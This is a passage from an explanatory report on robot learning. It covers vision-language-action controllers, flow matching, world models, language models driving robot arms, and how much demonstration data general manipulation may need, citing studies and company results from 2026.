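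Binder also expects somebody to automate the last tasks while output is growing. At his estimate of roughly one doubling a year, twentyfold growth would take a little over four years, so the work would have to be done in that time. Anthropic estimates that over the past fifty years, robots have become able each year to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, it would take 34 years for robots to become able to do half of the physical work they can't do now. AGI might speed this up, as Binder would argue, but the speed-up would have to be enormous.

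Companies may not be in a hurry either. Lee expects them to automate 95% to 99% of a job with cheap specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. The costs in Anthropic's study fit this: robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and El Español reports that automating the work of welders, cleaners and dishwashers costs between 3.8 and almost 6 times as much as employing someone. Dagens PS explains that welding robots need extra equipment for the work around the weld. But these comparisons use today's wages. If a shortage of people were holding back a booming machine economy, pay for the remaining jobs would rise sharply, and it would be worth spending far more to automate them.

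### What chip workers know

A robot with excellent hands may still lack the knowledge a job requires. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on what individual workers know, such as which settings prevent a specific fault on a specific machine. He suspects that other industries also rely on knowledge that hasn't been written down.

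Cotra answers that companies will use reinforcement learning to train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the job as a capable newcomer would, by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first, and improving through trial and error.

Replacing a chip factory's staff would save their salaries, but Lee doubted that it would make the factory run much faster. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is preparing to make. Lee accepted that more factories would be profitable, but still wondered whether the hard part of building them was the physical work or the expertise that nobody has written down.

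Binder is less worried about tacit knowledge, because office jobs are full of it too. An AI that could do every remote job would already have to be good at picking it up, and one copy could share what it learned with all the others.

Lee's thought experiment is harsher than ordinary automation, in which AI would work beside the experts for years before replacing them. Cotra's first answer seems good enough for ordinary automation, provided chipmakers let AI companies record what their staff do. If the experts did vanish, AI would have to rely on her second answer, trial and error, which is an expensive way to learn chipmaking. A wrong setting can ruin a batch of wafers, and the fault may not show until somebody tests the finished chips.

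## How learned controllers turn images and instructions into movement

A robot that has the knowledge for a job must still turn it into motor commands many times a second while the objects in front of it move. Many newer robots do this with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is trained on recordings of robots at work and accepts instructions in ordinary language.

### From an instruction to a movement

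Suppose a kitchen robot receives the instruction "put the cup in the sink". Its VLA runs through the same cycle again and again:

1. Software cuts each camera image into small patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers, called a token. It does the same with the words of the instruction, and usually adds the current angles of the robot's joints.
2. A large network processes all the tokens together. Its makers first trained it on images and text from the internet, so it can connect the word "cup" with the patches that show a cup, even a cup that appears in no robot recording.
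3. An action module turns the result into a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. Each movement is either a set of joint angles or a position and rotation for the gripper. In the second case a standard calculation, inverse kinematics, finds joint angles that put the gripper there.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again.

The cycle needs no written plan such as "grasp, lift, carry, release". In the recordings those movements follow one another, and the network outputs the movement that usually followed pictures like the current ones. This works well for moving the cup, but less well if the robot has to rinse it twice, because the scene may look the same after the first rinse as after the second.

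Language models were first used in robotics as planners. In 2022 Google researchers built SayCan, in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like "obtain a rag", and other software produced the movements. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* recounts how Google removed that division a year later by training a language model that could already interpret images on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result was RT-2, the first VLA. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and needed four AI chips outside the robot. It produced one to three commands a second, too slow to catch a tipping cup.

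### Flow matching

RT-2 generated the numbers for each movement one at a time, much as a chatbot generates words. Many later VLAs, including Physical Intelligence's π0, use a method called flow matching to generate a whole chunk of movements at once.

Flow matching helps a network copy people who do the same task in different ways. Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and the cup, and half the demonstrators went round it 10 centimetres to the left and half 10 centimetres to the right. If the network must output a single path, the one that minimises squared error is the average, which runs straight into the bottle. A flow-matching network instead learns to turn random numbers into one of the movements that people made.

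For each training example, the software takes a recorded chunk of movements, *a*, and a list of random numbers of the same length, *e*. It picks a time *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

*x* = (1 − *t*) × *e* + *t* × *a*

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the recorded movement. In between, *x* travels in a straight line from one to the other at a constant rate, *a* − *e*. The network, *v*, receives the mixture, the time, and the robot's observations *o* (images, instruction and joint angles), and has to predict that rate. Training adjusts the network to make this error as small as possible on average:

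error = ‖*v*(*x*, *t*, *o*) − (*a* − *e*)‖²

The squared double bars mean that the software squares the difference for each number in the chunk and adds the results. If one recorded number is 10, the noise is 2 and *t* is 0.25, then the mixture is 4 and the correct prediction is 8.

A working robot has no recorded movement to aim at. The controller starts from fresh noise, gets a direction from the network, takes a small step that way and repeats, perhaps ten times. In the bottle example, both routes reach the cup, and the robot takes the one near 10 centimetres to the left if the noise starts below zero, or the one near 10 centimetres to the right if it starts above zero.

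Understanding Robots reports that π0, which has 3.3 billion parameters, takes 73 milliseconds to produce a one-second chunk of actions. If the cup slides just after the cameras take their pictures, a robot that carries out the whole chunk will close its gripper on air. Replanning before the chunk ends shortens the time the robot spends acting on old images, and π0 is easily fast enough to do this.

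### Slow and fast control

Small networks react quickly but are poor at planning long jobs and coping with unfamiliar places. The largest VLAs in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, whereas GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, is estimated to have trillions. A model with trillions of parameters can't run on board a robot, and it takes seconds to answer.

Many systems therefore pair a large, slow model with a small, fast one. Google DeepMind developed Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 for the slow role, and TechRound's *Robots that understand the world are coming* describes it as a reasoning layer above the systems that handle physical movement. The link between the models is the weak point. The large model may identify a cup as thin glass, but this helps only if the small one receives that information and has learned to grip more gently in response.

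The speed the lower model needs depends on the robot's body. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes roughly 83 commands a second. Language models managed 0.2 to 0.4 a second without reasoning, so a robot that tripped would fall before the next command arrived. An arm fixed to a table can wait for the next command, unless it is holding something that slips.

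### Practice after imitation

A controller that only copies demonstrations tends to drift. If it places the gripper slightly off, the next camera image differs slightly from any in its recordings, so it makes a worse movement and soon reaches a scene for which it has no example. Demonstrators rarely make these mistakes, so their recordings don't show how to recover from them. The controller also learns to move at the demonstrators' pace, which is often slow because teleoperation is awkward.

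Reinforcement learning can help with both problems, because it makes the movements that led to better scores more likely, whether a person demonstrated them or the robot found them itself. Imitation has to come first because a robot that started by moving at random would almost never get a cup into the sink, so nearly every attempt would score zero and the robot would learn nothing from it. A robot that already succeeds half the time can compare its successes with its failures.

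Physical Intelligence described one such method, called RECAP, in November 2025. A second network learns to predict how far the robot is from finishing. The method then labels each recorded movement good or bad according to whether it left the robot closer to finishing than expected, and the controller trains on all the movements with their labels. In use, the controller receives the "good" label so that it produces movements like the good ones. People also take over by teleoperation when the robot gets into trouble, which adds the missing examples of recovery. The company reported that RECAP more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks. Its tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. The company ran these tests itself, and the robot had practised the same tasks it was tested on, so the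 results show that practice improves a skill but give little evidence about whether the improvement spreads to other skills.

### Predicting the picture before the movement

A VLA turns images directly into movements. A world-action model first predicts how the scene should look a moment later, then works out which movements would produce that scene. It makes the prediction with a world model, a network that forecasts how a scene will change.

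*GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) describes such a system with three parts. The first compresses each camera image into just 24 tokens. The second, a visual planner, uses the compressed images and the instruction to predict future ones, such as the gripper around the cup and then the cup over the sink. Video generators usually need many small steps to turn noise into images, which would be too slow here, so the planner builds on a variant of flow matching that learns the average direction over the whole path from noise to image and covers it in one step. The third part, an inverse dynamics model, compares the present scene with the predicted one and outputs the movements that would lead from one to the other.

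The main advantage is that the two halves can learn from data a VLA can't easily use. The planner needs only video, with no record of motor commands. The inverse dynamics model needs recordings of robot movements, but they don't have to include instructions or show the robot succeeding. If the gripper knocks the cup over while tidying up, the recording still shows accurately which commands moved the arm where.

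Combining the planner with the network that produces movement causes a problem when a task can be done in more than one way. The planner might predict a picture of the gripper holding a cup by its handle, while the demonstrator in the recording held it by the rim. Either grip works, but a network trained to match the rim movement to the handle picture learns the wrong movement for that picture. To avoid this, AgiBot's system generates several predictions and trains only on those that fit the recorded movement.

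*GE-Act 2.0* tested its system on 100 tasks with real robots, using new scenes, objects and lighting, and no extra training for any task. The main robot succeeded 44.1% of the time. In separate language tests under the same conditions, the system correctly interpreted references to an object, colour, shape or position in at least 90% of trials. The two sets of tests aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that when the robot failed, it had usually identified the right object but handled it badly. A single system's success rate can't show whether predicting pictures first works better than using a VLA trained on the same recordings.

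### Why robots could do backflips before they could tidy up

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person has. The best robot time a year earlier was over 20 seconds. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports this result and quotes Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, as saying that acrobatics are very hard for people while "something as simple as picking up a Coke can" is very hard for robots.

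Robots can learn to run in large part because running is easy to simulate. A running robot deals mainly with its own body and the ground. Its makers know the weight of each limb and the strength of each motor, and hard floors behave in much the same way everywhere. Success is also easy to score, since the simulated robot can earn points for staying upright, moving forward or matching a recorded dance. A computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once, vary the friction and weights slightly in each, and produce a controller that also works on the real machine.

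Handling objects offers fewer of these advantages. Objects in a kitchen differ in shape, softness and slipperiness, and the outcome often depends on the few square millimetres where a finger touches a surface. If a simulator gets the friction of a wet cup slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that drops the cup. The robot also has to see the cup, whereas many walking controllers use no cameras, only joint sensors and a balance sensor in the body.

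Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the result the "blind gymnast" problem. As The Economist explains in an article republished by the Hindustan Times, a robot trained this way is like a gymnast performing a practised routine blindfolded, and it falls if it meets a kerb, a wall or a small child. Programmers can add kerbs to the simulation, but that prepares the robot only for kerbs. Even ordinary walking can fail where the real world differs from the training conditions. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, a Fauna Robotics robot coped with almost every surface but failed on a carpet with an unusually rough texture, so the engineers bought many more carpets.

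World models offer a way round this, because a network trained on video of real places can generate similarly messy practice scenes. Makers of self-driving cars already train with them. But the models are bad at simulating situations missing from their training data, so people still have to record those situations.

Epoch AI finds that robots that mainly need to move around are also well ahead of object-handling robots in commercial use. They already deliver food in several cities and inspect remote infrastructure. Being able to do a backflip is therefore poor evidence that a robot is close to doing useful manual work.

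### Language models at the controls

All the methods described so far involve training on robot data, real or simulated. If a general language model could control a robot without that training, AI progress on desk work would carry over to physical work much more directly.

Berman and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by connecting language models to several robots, mostly simulated. In one set-up, the model received pictures of a kitchen scene and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and chose each movement of a robot arm itself. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks in LIBERO, a standard test set. MolmoAct, a VLA, scored 86% on LIBERO, according to Understanding Robots. No model ever got the humanoid robot up from the floor. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the models generated their responses, so the results don't measure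 whether the models are fast enough to control a robot in real time.

The language models did better when a trained controller handled the movement. When one controlled a four-legged robot's gait, they could steer the robot through simple environments. In another setup, a VLA proposed arm movements and the language model accepted or overruled them. This usually worked worse than using the VLA alone, because the language model overruled good proposals, but the strongest language models helped on tasks the VLA couldn't do by itself.

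OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later, and people soon began connecting it to robots. The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times says that Astra was not designed to interact with the physical world but, when connected to a robotic arm, "can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge". Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, posted a video of the original demonstration. He gave Astra a cheap arm, paintbrushes and a reference image, and the result was very good after five iterations. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report on these experiments, identifies the arm as an SO-101, which costs about $150. Astra planned where to begin and used a camera to track its progress as it painted. It chose positions for the end of the arm, and inverse kinematics converted them into joint movements.

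The painting shows that Astra can relate what it sees to where the arm should go, and can correct itself over many steps. But the task left out most of what makes manual work hard. The picture stayed still while Astra was thinking, so being slow didn't matter. A brush needs only light pressure, and a misplaced stroke doesn't end the attempt the way a dropped cup does. One good picture on the fifth try also doesn't establish a success rate.

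Robocurve, an independent evaluator, found that Astra succeeded at putting a block into a bowl 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Huxiu reports that Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at that task, but only 2 of 20 at fitting a round puzzle piece into its recess. When someone had Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands a second, the run lasted five seconds because the model couldn't keep up. Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. Understanding Robots attributes this lead to tasks that need general knowledge more than skill, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra did badly at precise work such as inserting tubes into a rack, where the specialised models were better.

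Some of the slowness comes from the software connecting the model to the robot rather than from the model. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test in which Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. Astra first used the original control software, then a version that let it adjust the speed and send several commands without waiting for a new response each time. Successes rose from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10, the average processing cost fell from $164.34 to $12.72, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, which is still slow for this task. Sending several commands at once works much like the action chunk in a VLA.

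A language model can also write a robot's control program in advance. In *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization*, a coding agent wrote and improved a program that then ran without calling a language model. The program succeeded in 45.0% of 3,000 trials on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, positions and wording of the original LIBERO tasks. Two well-known VLAs, π0 and OpenVLA, scored zero on every type of change. A VLA can do very well on familiar tasks and fail completely when they are rearranged, so scores like MolmoAct's 86% may not carry over to altered tasks.

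By late November 2026 newer models had improved further, though grasping remained a weakness. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, had nine of them control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports that all nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, and that the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. None got any laundry into the washing machine. In every successful attempt to shelve a box, the robot pressed the box between its palms without using its fingers.

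Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model might come to do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over everything, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and because a robot that depends on a distant model is stuck if its connection drops. Faster chips could solve the speed problem, but the connection problem would remain for as long as the best models are too big for a robot to carry. A small onboard model therefore looks necessary for any robot that has to keep its balance or work near people. General models could still supply much of the intelligence, but someone has to train the small model for the robot's own body.

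### Moving a controller to another body

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embodiment gap" for the difference between having a model or data that several robots can share and having one particular robot carry out the task. The plan for the cup transfers easily, since any robot must reach it, grip it and carry it to the sink, but the movements transfer much less well.

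Suppose a company trains its VLA on one arm and then buys a different one. The old arm accepted gripper positions but the new one may need joint angles, so engineers have to convert the commands. They also have to measure where the new cameras sit relative to the new gripper, or the robot will reach slightly to one side of the cup. Even if both arms accept the same command, such as "move two centimetres down", the stiffer arm may press harder on contact. A hand with three fingers needs a different grasp from a gripper with two. The robot also needs safe ways to stop, and to recover when it drops the cup. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 systems and families of methods by the stage where most work remained, and placed none at the stopping and recovery stage. They take this as a sign that researchers have neglected the problem, and warn that it doesn't mean the problem is solved.

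Robots' Last Exam, which tests language models on whole jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses and laboratories, gives an idea of how much difficulty a body adds. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc*, a Vietnamese news report, describes two versions. In one, the model controls free-floating grippers and a camera it can put anywhere, and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of the 16 jobs. In the other, the model controls a simulated two-armed robot, the Astribot S1, and none of the nine models completed any. The robot has limited reach, a less convenient view and joints to coordinate, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of these. Neither version tests a controller that has moved from one robot to another.

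*GE-Act 2.0* comes closer to testing whether data from one robot helps another. AgiBot's second robot supplied less than 2% of the recordings in the final stage of training, yet its success rate rose from 13.4% to 31.1% as the team added data, nearly all of it from other robots. Data from the other robots therefore helped, though the second robot remained 13 percentage points behind the main one.

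Companies can avoid some of the work by building many robots with the same body, so that every recording fits every machine. But that body includes the hands, so if a manufacturer later fits better ones, its old recordings will still show how to grip a cup with the old hands.

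## How much training data general manipulation takes

Robot companies have to record most of their own training data, and a well-known estimate puts them 100,000 years behind the makers of chatbots.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, published the estimate in an August 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics*. In a longer version, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything in the training data of a large vision-language model. Robots need a different kind of data, video paired with a record of the robot's movements. The largest teleoperated dataset he knew of contained about one year of this data, which many robots working in parallel had produced in just under a year. At that pace, he says, a general-purpose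 robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

Goldberg takes the conversion from tokens to years from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and doesn't show the working, but a simple calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens and a token is about three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would take about 86,000 years to read it all.

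Data collection has already sped up. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a 2026 paper from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of recorded handling. That is about 11 years of continuous time, which is 11 times Goldberg's largest dataset but roughly a hundredth of one per cent of his 100,000-year figure. If datasets kept growing elevenfold each year, they would reach that figure in under four years. This projection is no more reliable than Goldberg's, since it rests on two datasets of different kinds, but it shows how much the timeline depends on the pace of collection. Ten thousand people each recording 2,000 hours a year would produce about 2,300 years of data annually.

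The comparison also treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of movement, and nobody has shown that robots need as many hours of data as chatbots. An hour of reading covers 15,000 words, which rarely repeat in the same order, while an hour of towel-folding may contain the same fold forty times, so robots might need even more hours than Goldberg's figure suggests. But most VLAs have already learned from the internet what towels and cups look like, and only have to learn how to move them. Children also learn to handle most household objects within ten years, although, as Moravec argued, evolution gave them a long head start.

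### Where the recordings come from

Companies can get data in several ways, and the cheaper methods usually leave out something that the robot needs.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High, because every robot needs an operator | Real robot and real objects | Variety, and usually touch |
| Hand-held grippers | Lower, because no robot is needed | Real objects and places | The movements of the robot's own arm and base |
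| Video of people working | Very low if the video already exists | Real objects and places | Exact positions in three dimensions, and force |
| Simulation | Low per hour once somebody has built it | Good for walking, poor for contact | Fine details of friction and deformation |
| World models | Mostly computing power | Realistic pictures, unreliable physics | Situations missing from their own training video |
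| Robots already at work | Low, because the work pays for it | Real robot doing a real job | Variety of tasks |

In teleoperation, the operator chooses every motion and the robot records the exact position of each joint. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes the method as slow and expensive, and says it tends to repeat a narrow set of tasks in a few places. Most of these recordings also lack the touch data that Brooks considers essential. One exception is the RH20T dataset, whose roughly 1,100 hours include force readings and sound. AI could eventually replace the operator. In the *SEAR* experiments, an AI agent recorded its own successful runs and trained a network on them.

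A hand-held gripper is a robot's gripper with a handle and a camera, so people can make recordings in homes, shops, offices and factories without bringing a robot. The recordings also need written descriptions, and writing them by hand for 100,000 hours would take far too long. Xiaomi used software to cut the recordings into equal segments and a vision-language model to describe how the scene changed in each, which took about two weeks. A person's arm can make movements that a robot's arm can't, so Xiaomi followed training on these recordings with about 10,000 hours of further training, mostly on robot data.

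Video of people working is far more plentiful. Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years, but considers it unreliable for training because software can't recover precise finger positions from a flat picture. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an attempt to use such video anyway. The team began with 1,933 hours of first-person recordings that came with estimates of the hands' positions. Its software places an imaginary gripper midway between the thumb and a point near the first two fingertips, and opens it to the distance between them. It then erases the person's arms, draws in a robot's arms and slows the movement to a robot's pace. The team repeated this for 15 two-armed robots and produced 24,808 hours.

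Those hours contain the same human movements many times over. The cup in the picture rises because a human hand lifted it, so a real gripper making the same movement might have dropped it. A controller can still learn from the result roughly where to reach and in what order, even if it has to learn how hard to squeeze from other data.

Simulations don't model contact accurately enough to replace real recordings. Goldberg says that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. World models also need recordings to learn from.

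Robots already at work produce real-world data cheaply. Ambi Robotics, a company that Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels. That is twice as much as Xiaomi's collection, but it covers little besides parcels. Most industrial robots repeat one motion all day, so their owners save little of the data, and saving more would add little variety.

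Raw hour counts can also include a lot of unusable data. When the Qwen team checked whether robots' recorded movements followed their recorded commands, 81% of the episodes in one part of a public dataset failed. Unsynchronized clocks or lost data can cause such mismatches. The team also found that datasets from the same robot model could use different conventions for joint angles, so the same number could mean different positions.

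### What more data has achieved

Three large studies from 2026 tested their models on real robots. In each case the developer ran most of the tests itself.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) measured how much the hand-held recordings helped, using only up to about 20,000 hours of them because computing power was limited. The team trained versions of the model on different amounts of these recordings, then gave each version the same training on robot data. They tested the robots on familiar tasks in new places and with new objects: storing shoes, packing bags, organising tables and tidying sofas.

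The robot's success rate rose from 26% with no hand-held recordings to 53% with about 2,500 hours of them, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. On the shoe task, its success rate rose from zero with no recordings to 75% with all of them. The gains shrank as the dataset grew, but success was still rising at 20,000 hours. The comparison went no further, so it doesn't show what the other 80,000 hours contributed.

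Xiaomi trained its model further on new tasks, using an average of nine hours of demonstrations per task. The model then succeeded in 75% of attempts at packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 40% after training on the same demonstrations. In a simulated kitchen, Xiaomi's model completed 57.1% of the multi-step tasks it had trained on, but 32.1% of new combinations of familiar steps.

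The Qwen team used about 38,100 hours of data, all from public robot datasets and videos of people. About two-thirds of it was converted human video, another 3,600 hours came from simulation, and fewer than 8,000 hours came from real robots. In one simulated comparison, the team trained the same network with and without this data, and found that it helped mainly when conditions changed. On LIBERO, where the test scenes resemble the training scenes, the network scored 99.1% with the extra data and 98.2% without it. On a different test, both versions trained in tidy scenes and then faced clutter, new backgrounds and changed lighting, and the network scored 62.6% with the extra data and 22.6% without it.

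After training on 22.9 hours of demonstrations on a real two-armed robot, the Qwen model succeeded on that robot in 35 of 40 attempts at four tasks involving unfamiliar objects, clutter or a flashing disco light. On RoboChallenge, a public set of 30 real-robot tasks, it ranked first among models that handle many tasks, with 45%, after training on demonstrations of those tasks. On another robot, it failed all ten attempts to insert a screw.

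The way companies combine their data can matter as much as the amount. The Qwen team tested four tasks on a robot that had no demonstrations of them, although a different robot had demonstrated related skills. The model succeeded 55% of the time when all robots shared a format for their movements, and 7.5% when the team simply joined the different formats.

*GE-Act 2.0* covered the widest range of skills. As AgiBot increased the data in the last stage of training from 300 hours to 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000, its main robot's success rate on the 100 tasks rose from 17.1% to 22.6%, 27.3% and 44.1%. The number of tasks the robot completed at least once rose from 39 to 76. These figures don't show what 300 hours can do alone, because every version started from parts that had already trained on more than 30,000 hours. The versions also didn't all use the same amount of computing, so more data may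 not explain the whole gain.

The results for individual skills are more useful for deciding what to record. With 824 hours of data on wiping, the robot succeeded 76.7% of the time, but with 65 hours on sweeping, a similar motion, it succeeded 3.3% of the time. With 16 hours on working a zip, it failed all 240 attempts. Across 19 groups of skills, ten times as much data was associated with about seven times the odds of success, enough to raise a 20% success rate to more than 60%. Some of this may be because people record more data on skills that are easier for robots. But handing an object from one arm to the other is hard, and with 591 hours of data the robot managed it 70% of the time.

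The gains from more data carried over to real robots, and to places and objects the robots had not seen. There is much less evidence that they carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Xiaomi's real-robot tests of new tasks relied on demonstrations, and AgiBot's training data included the skills it tested, except for very scarce ones.

### From one failure in ten to one in a thousand

A robot that succeeds 75% of the time is a good research result, but a factory needs far fewer failures. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how many more demonstrations it takes to reduce them. They used a simulated arm that learned by imitation to put a peg in a hole, stack narrow blocks and roll a ball to a target. For each task, the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, *N*:

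failure rate = *k* × *N*^(−*a*)

Here *k* is a constant and *a* measures how quickly more data reduces failures. Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 0.1%, a factor of 100, takes 100^(1/*a*) times as many demonstrations. With a gap of 10 millimetres between peg and hole, *a* was 0.72, so the robot would need about 600 times as many. With a gap of 5 millimetres, *a* was 0.35, and it would need about 520,000 times as many.

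Suppose 1,000 half-minute demonstrations, or about eight hours of data, reduce the failure rate to 10%. For the looser peg, reducing it to 0.1% would take 600,000 demonstrations, or 5,000 hours. For the tighter peg, even from the same starting point, it would take 520 million demonstrations, or nearly 500 years of continuous recording for a single task.

Xu and colleagues also worked out how the data needed for a fixed success rate depends on the precision of the task. If *P* is the gap in millimetres, then

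log *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*

where *m* and *n* are constants and *c* is the finest precision the whole system can reach. For the peg task *c* was 2.35 millimetres. As the gap shrinks towards that value, the fraction grows without limit, and the number of demonstrations grows even faster because the formula gives only its logarithm. At 2.35 millimetres no amount of data would be enough.

Removing the camera from the robot's wrist raised this limit to 3.85 millimetres, while clearer demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 millimetres. The original demonstrations came from a program that made two small corrections at the mouth of the hole, so nearly identical pictures could precede different movements. The clearer ones came from a program that pushed the peg straight in. It missed about half the time at 5 millimetres, but Xu and colleagues kept only its successes, and the controller learned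 more from those.

These are simple tasks, and all the results come from simulation. The experiments used roughly 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so the worked example goes far beyond what anyone tested. Reinforcement learning might also do better, because a robot that practises can train mainly on its own mistakes. Even the best version had a limit of 1 millimetre, and many assembly jobs need much tighter fits.

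The success rates in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* follow a similar curve, with *a* at about 0.3. If the curve continued, cutting failures on the paper's four household tasks from 25% to 2.5% would take about 2,000 times as much data, or 40 million hours. That is about 4,500 years of data, but the ten thousand people in the earlier example could record it in two years. The same calculation with the last two results from *GE-Act 2.0* gives more than 20 million years of data for a tenfold cut in failures.

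Each figure depends on only two or three measurements, so neither is a forecast. They differ enormously, partly because the companies tested different tasks. Xiaomi tested four that its robot data covered, while AgiBot tested a hundred, some of which had hardly any data. A few hundred hours of data on using zips might be enough to teach a robot that skill, so adding more of the same mixture would be a wasteful way to do it. The total number of hours is therefore a poor measure of how close robots are to general manipulation. The number of necessary skills that have enough data matters more, as does how precise those skills have to be.

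### Whether data alone will be enough

*Science Robotics* published a debate titled "Data will solve robotics and automation: True or False?" alongside Goldberg's editorial. The Robot Report says that in it, roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarise the field's argument over whether to collect more data or to program robots by "good old-fashioned engineering".

The case for data draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. As Goldberg summarises it, large models trained on data have overtaken the most careful analytical work throughout AI. Many people would say this has already happened in language, speech recognition and computer vision. Xiaomi's and AgiBot's results fit the pattern so far, since success was still rising at the largest amount of data in each comparison.

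Goldberg accepts that data will win eventually but disagrees about when, and he doubts that investors and the public will wait very long. He proposes combining learning with conventional engineering, which splits a problem into modules and solves each using known geometry and physics. In a parcel-sorting robot, for example, a trained network might choose where to grip the parcel, while standard software calculates a path for the arm that avoids the shelves. Engineers can test and replace each module without retraining the others, and can often guarantee how it will behave. In *Is Data all you need?* (2024), the abstract of an earlier talk, he compares this approach to brains, which also evolved in modules, and reports using it for untangling cables, surgical stitching and bagging.

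In Goldberg's plan, engineering also produces the missing data. Engineers make a robot reliable enough for customers to pay for, and the robot records data while it works, which helps improve it and teach it related skills. He calls this a "data flywheel". Ambi's machines went from sorting parcels to stacking them, and Waymo used data from its driverless taxis to teach them to merge onto motorways. Neither system has to be perfect at the start, because people step in remotely when a taxi can't handle a situation or a machine drops a parcel, which happens a few times an hour.

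Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a stake in this argument, but Xu and colleagues independently support part of it. In their experiments, adding a camera or choosing better demonstrations allowed a level of precision that more data alone could not. They also note that conventional controllers have long done precise work without demonstrations. For a fixed factory job, engineering plus a modest amount of data looks like the faster route.

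It is less clear that the flywheel leads to general manipulation. Stacking parcels is similar to sorting them, but neither is similar to fitting a gasket or changing a bed. To get from parcels to those tasks, companies would need a chain of jobs, each similar enough to the last that a robot could learn it with little new data, and valuable enough that somebody would buy the robot. Hand-held grippers, which Goldberg's editorial doesn't discuss, avoid this problem because people can use them to record a job years before any robot can do it.

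Most companies combine large datasets with conventional engineering. The Qwen team relied on a large dataset, but it also needed filters to remove bad recordings, geometry to convert every robot's movements into a common form, and conventional calculations to fit virtual robot arms to human hands.

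## Robot hands, touch, strength and durability

Rodney Brooks thinks today's humanoid robots will stay clumsy however many recordings companies collect, because their training data lacks touch. Robot hands also have to be strong and last for years, which training data can't provide.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, argues roughly as follows:

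1. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
2. Learning from huge datasets has worked where engineers already knew how to capture the right signal.
3. Nobody knows how to capture touch that well, and the humanoid companies record mostly video.
4. So more of the same recordings won't produce human-like dexterity.

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure, some to stretched skin, and some to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks also describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips and she takes four times as long, although she can still feel the rest of her hand.

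Brooks supports the second premise with the examples of speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Telephone engineers had spent decades working out which parts of a voice a listener needs, and cameras and writing already captured what people need to understand a scene or a sentence. No equivalent technology exists for recording touch, transmitting it and playing it back.

This history shows that well-chosen inputs help, but not that learning fails without them. Brooks himself says that language models became fluent without the experience of the physical world that everyone had expected them to need. His argument is also narrower than his title suggests. He told readers that he was objecting to training on ordinary camera images alone, which Tesla and Figure had said they would do, and he praises university experiments that also record touch.

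### What people can do without feeling

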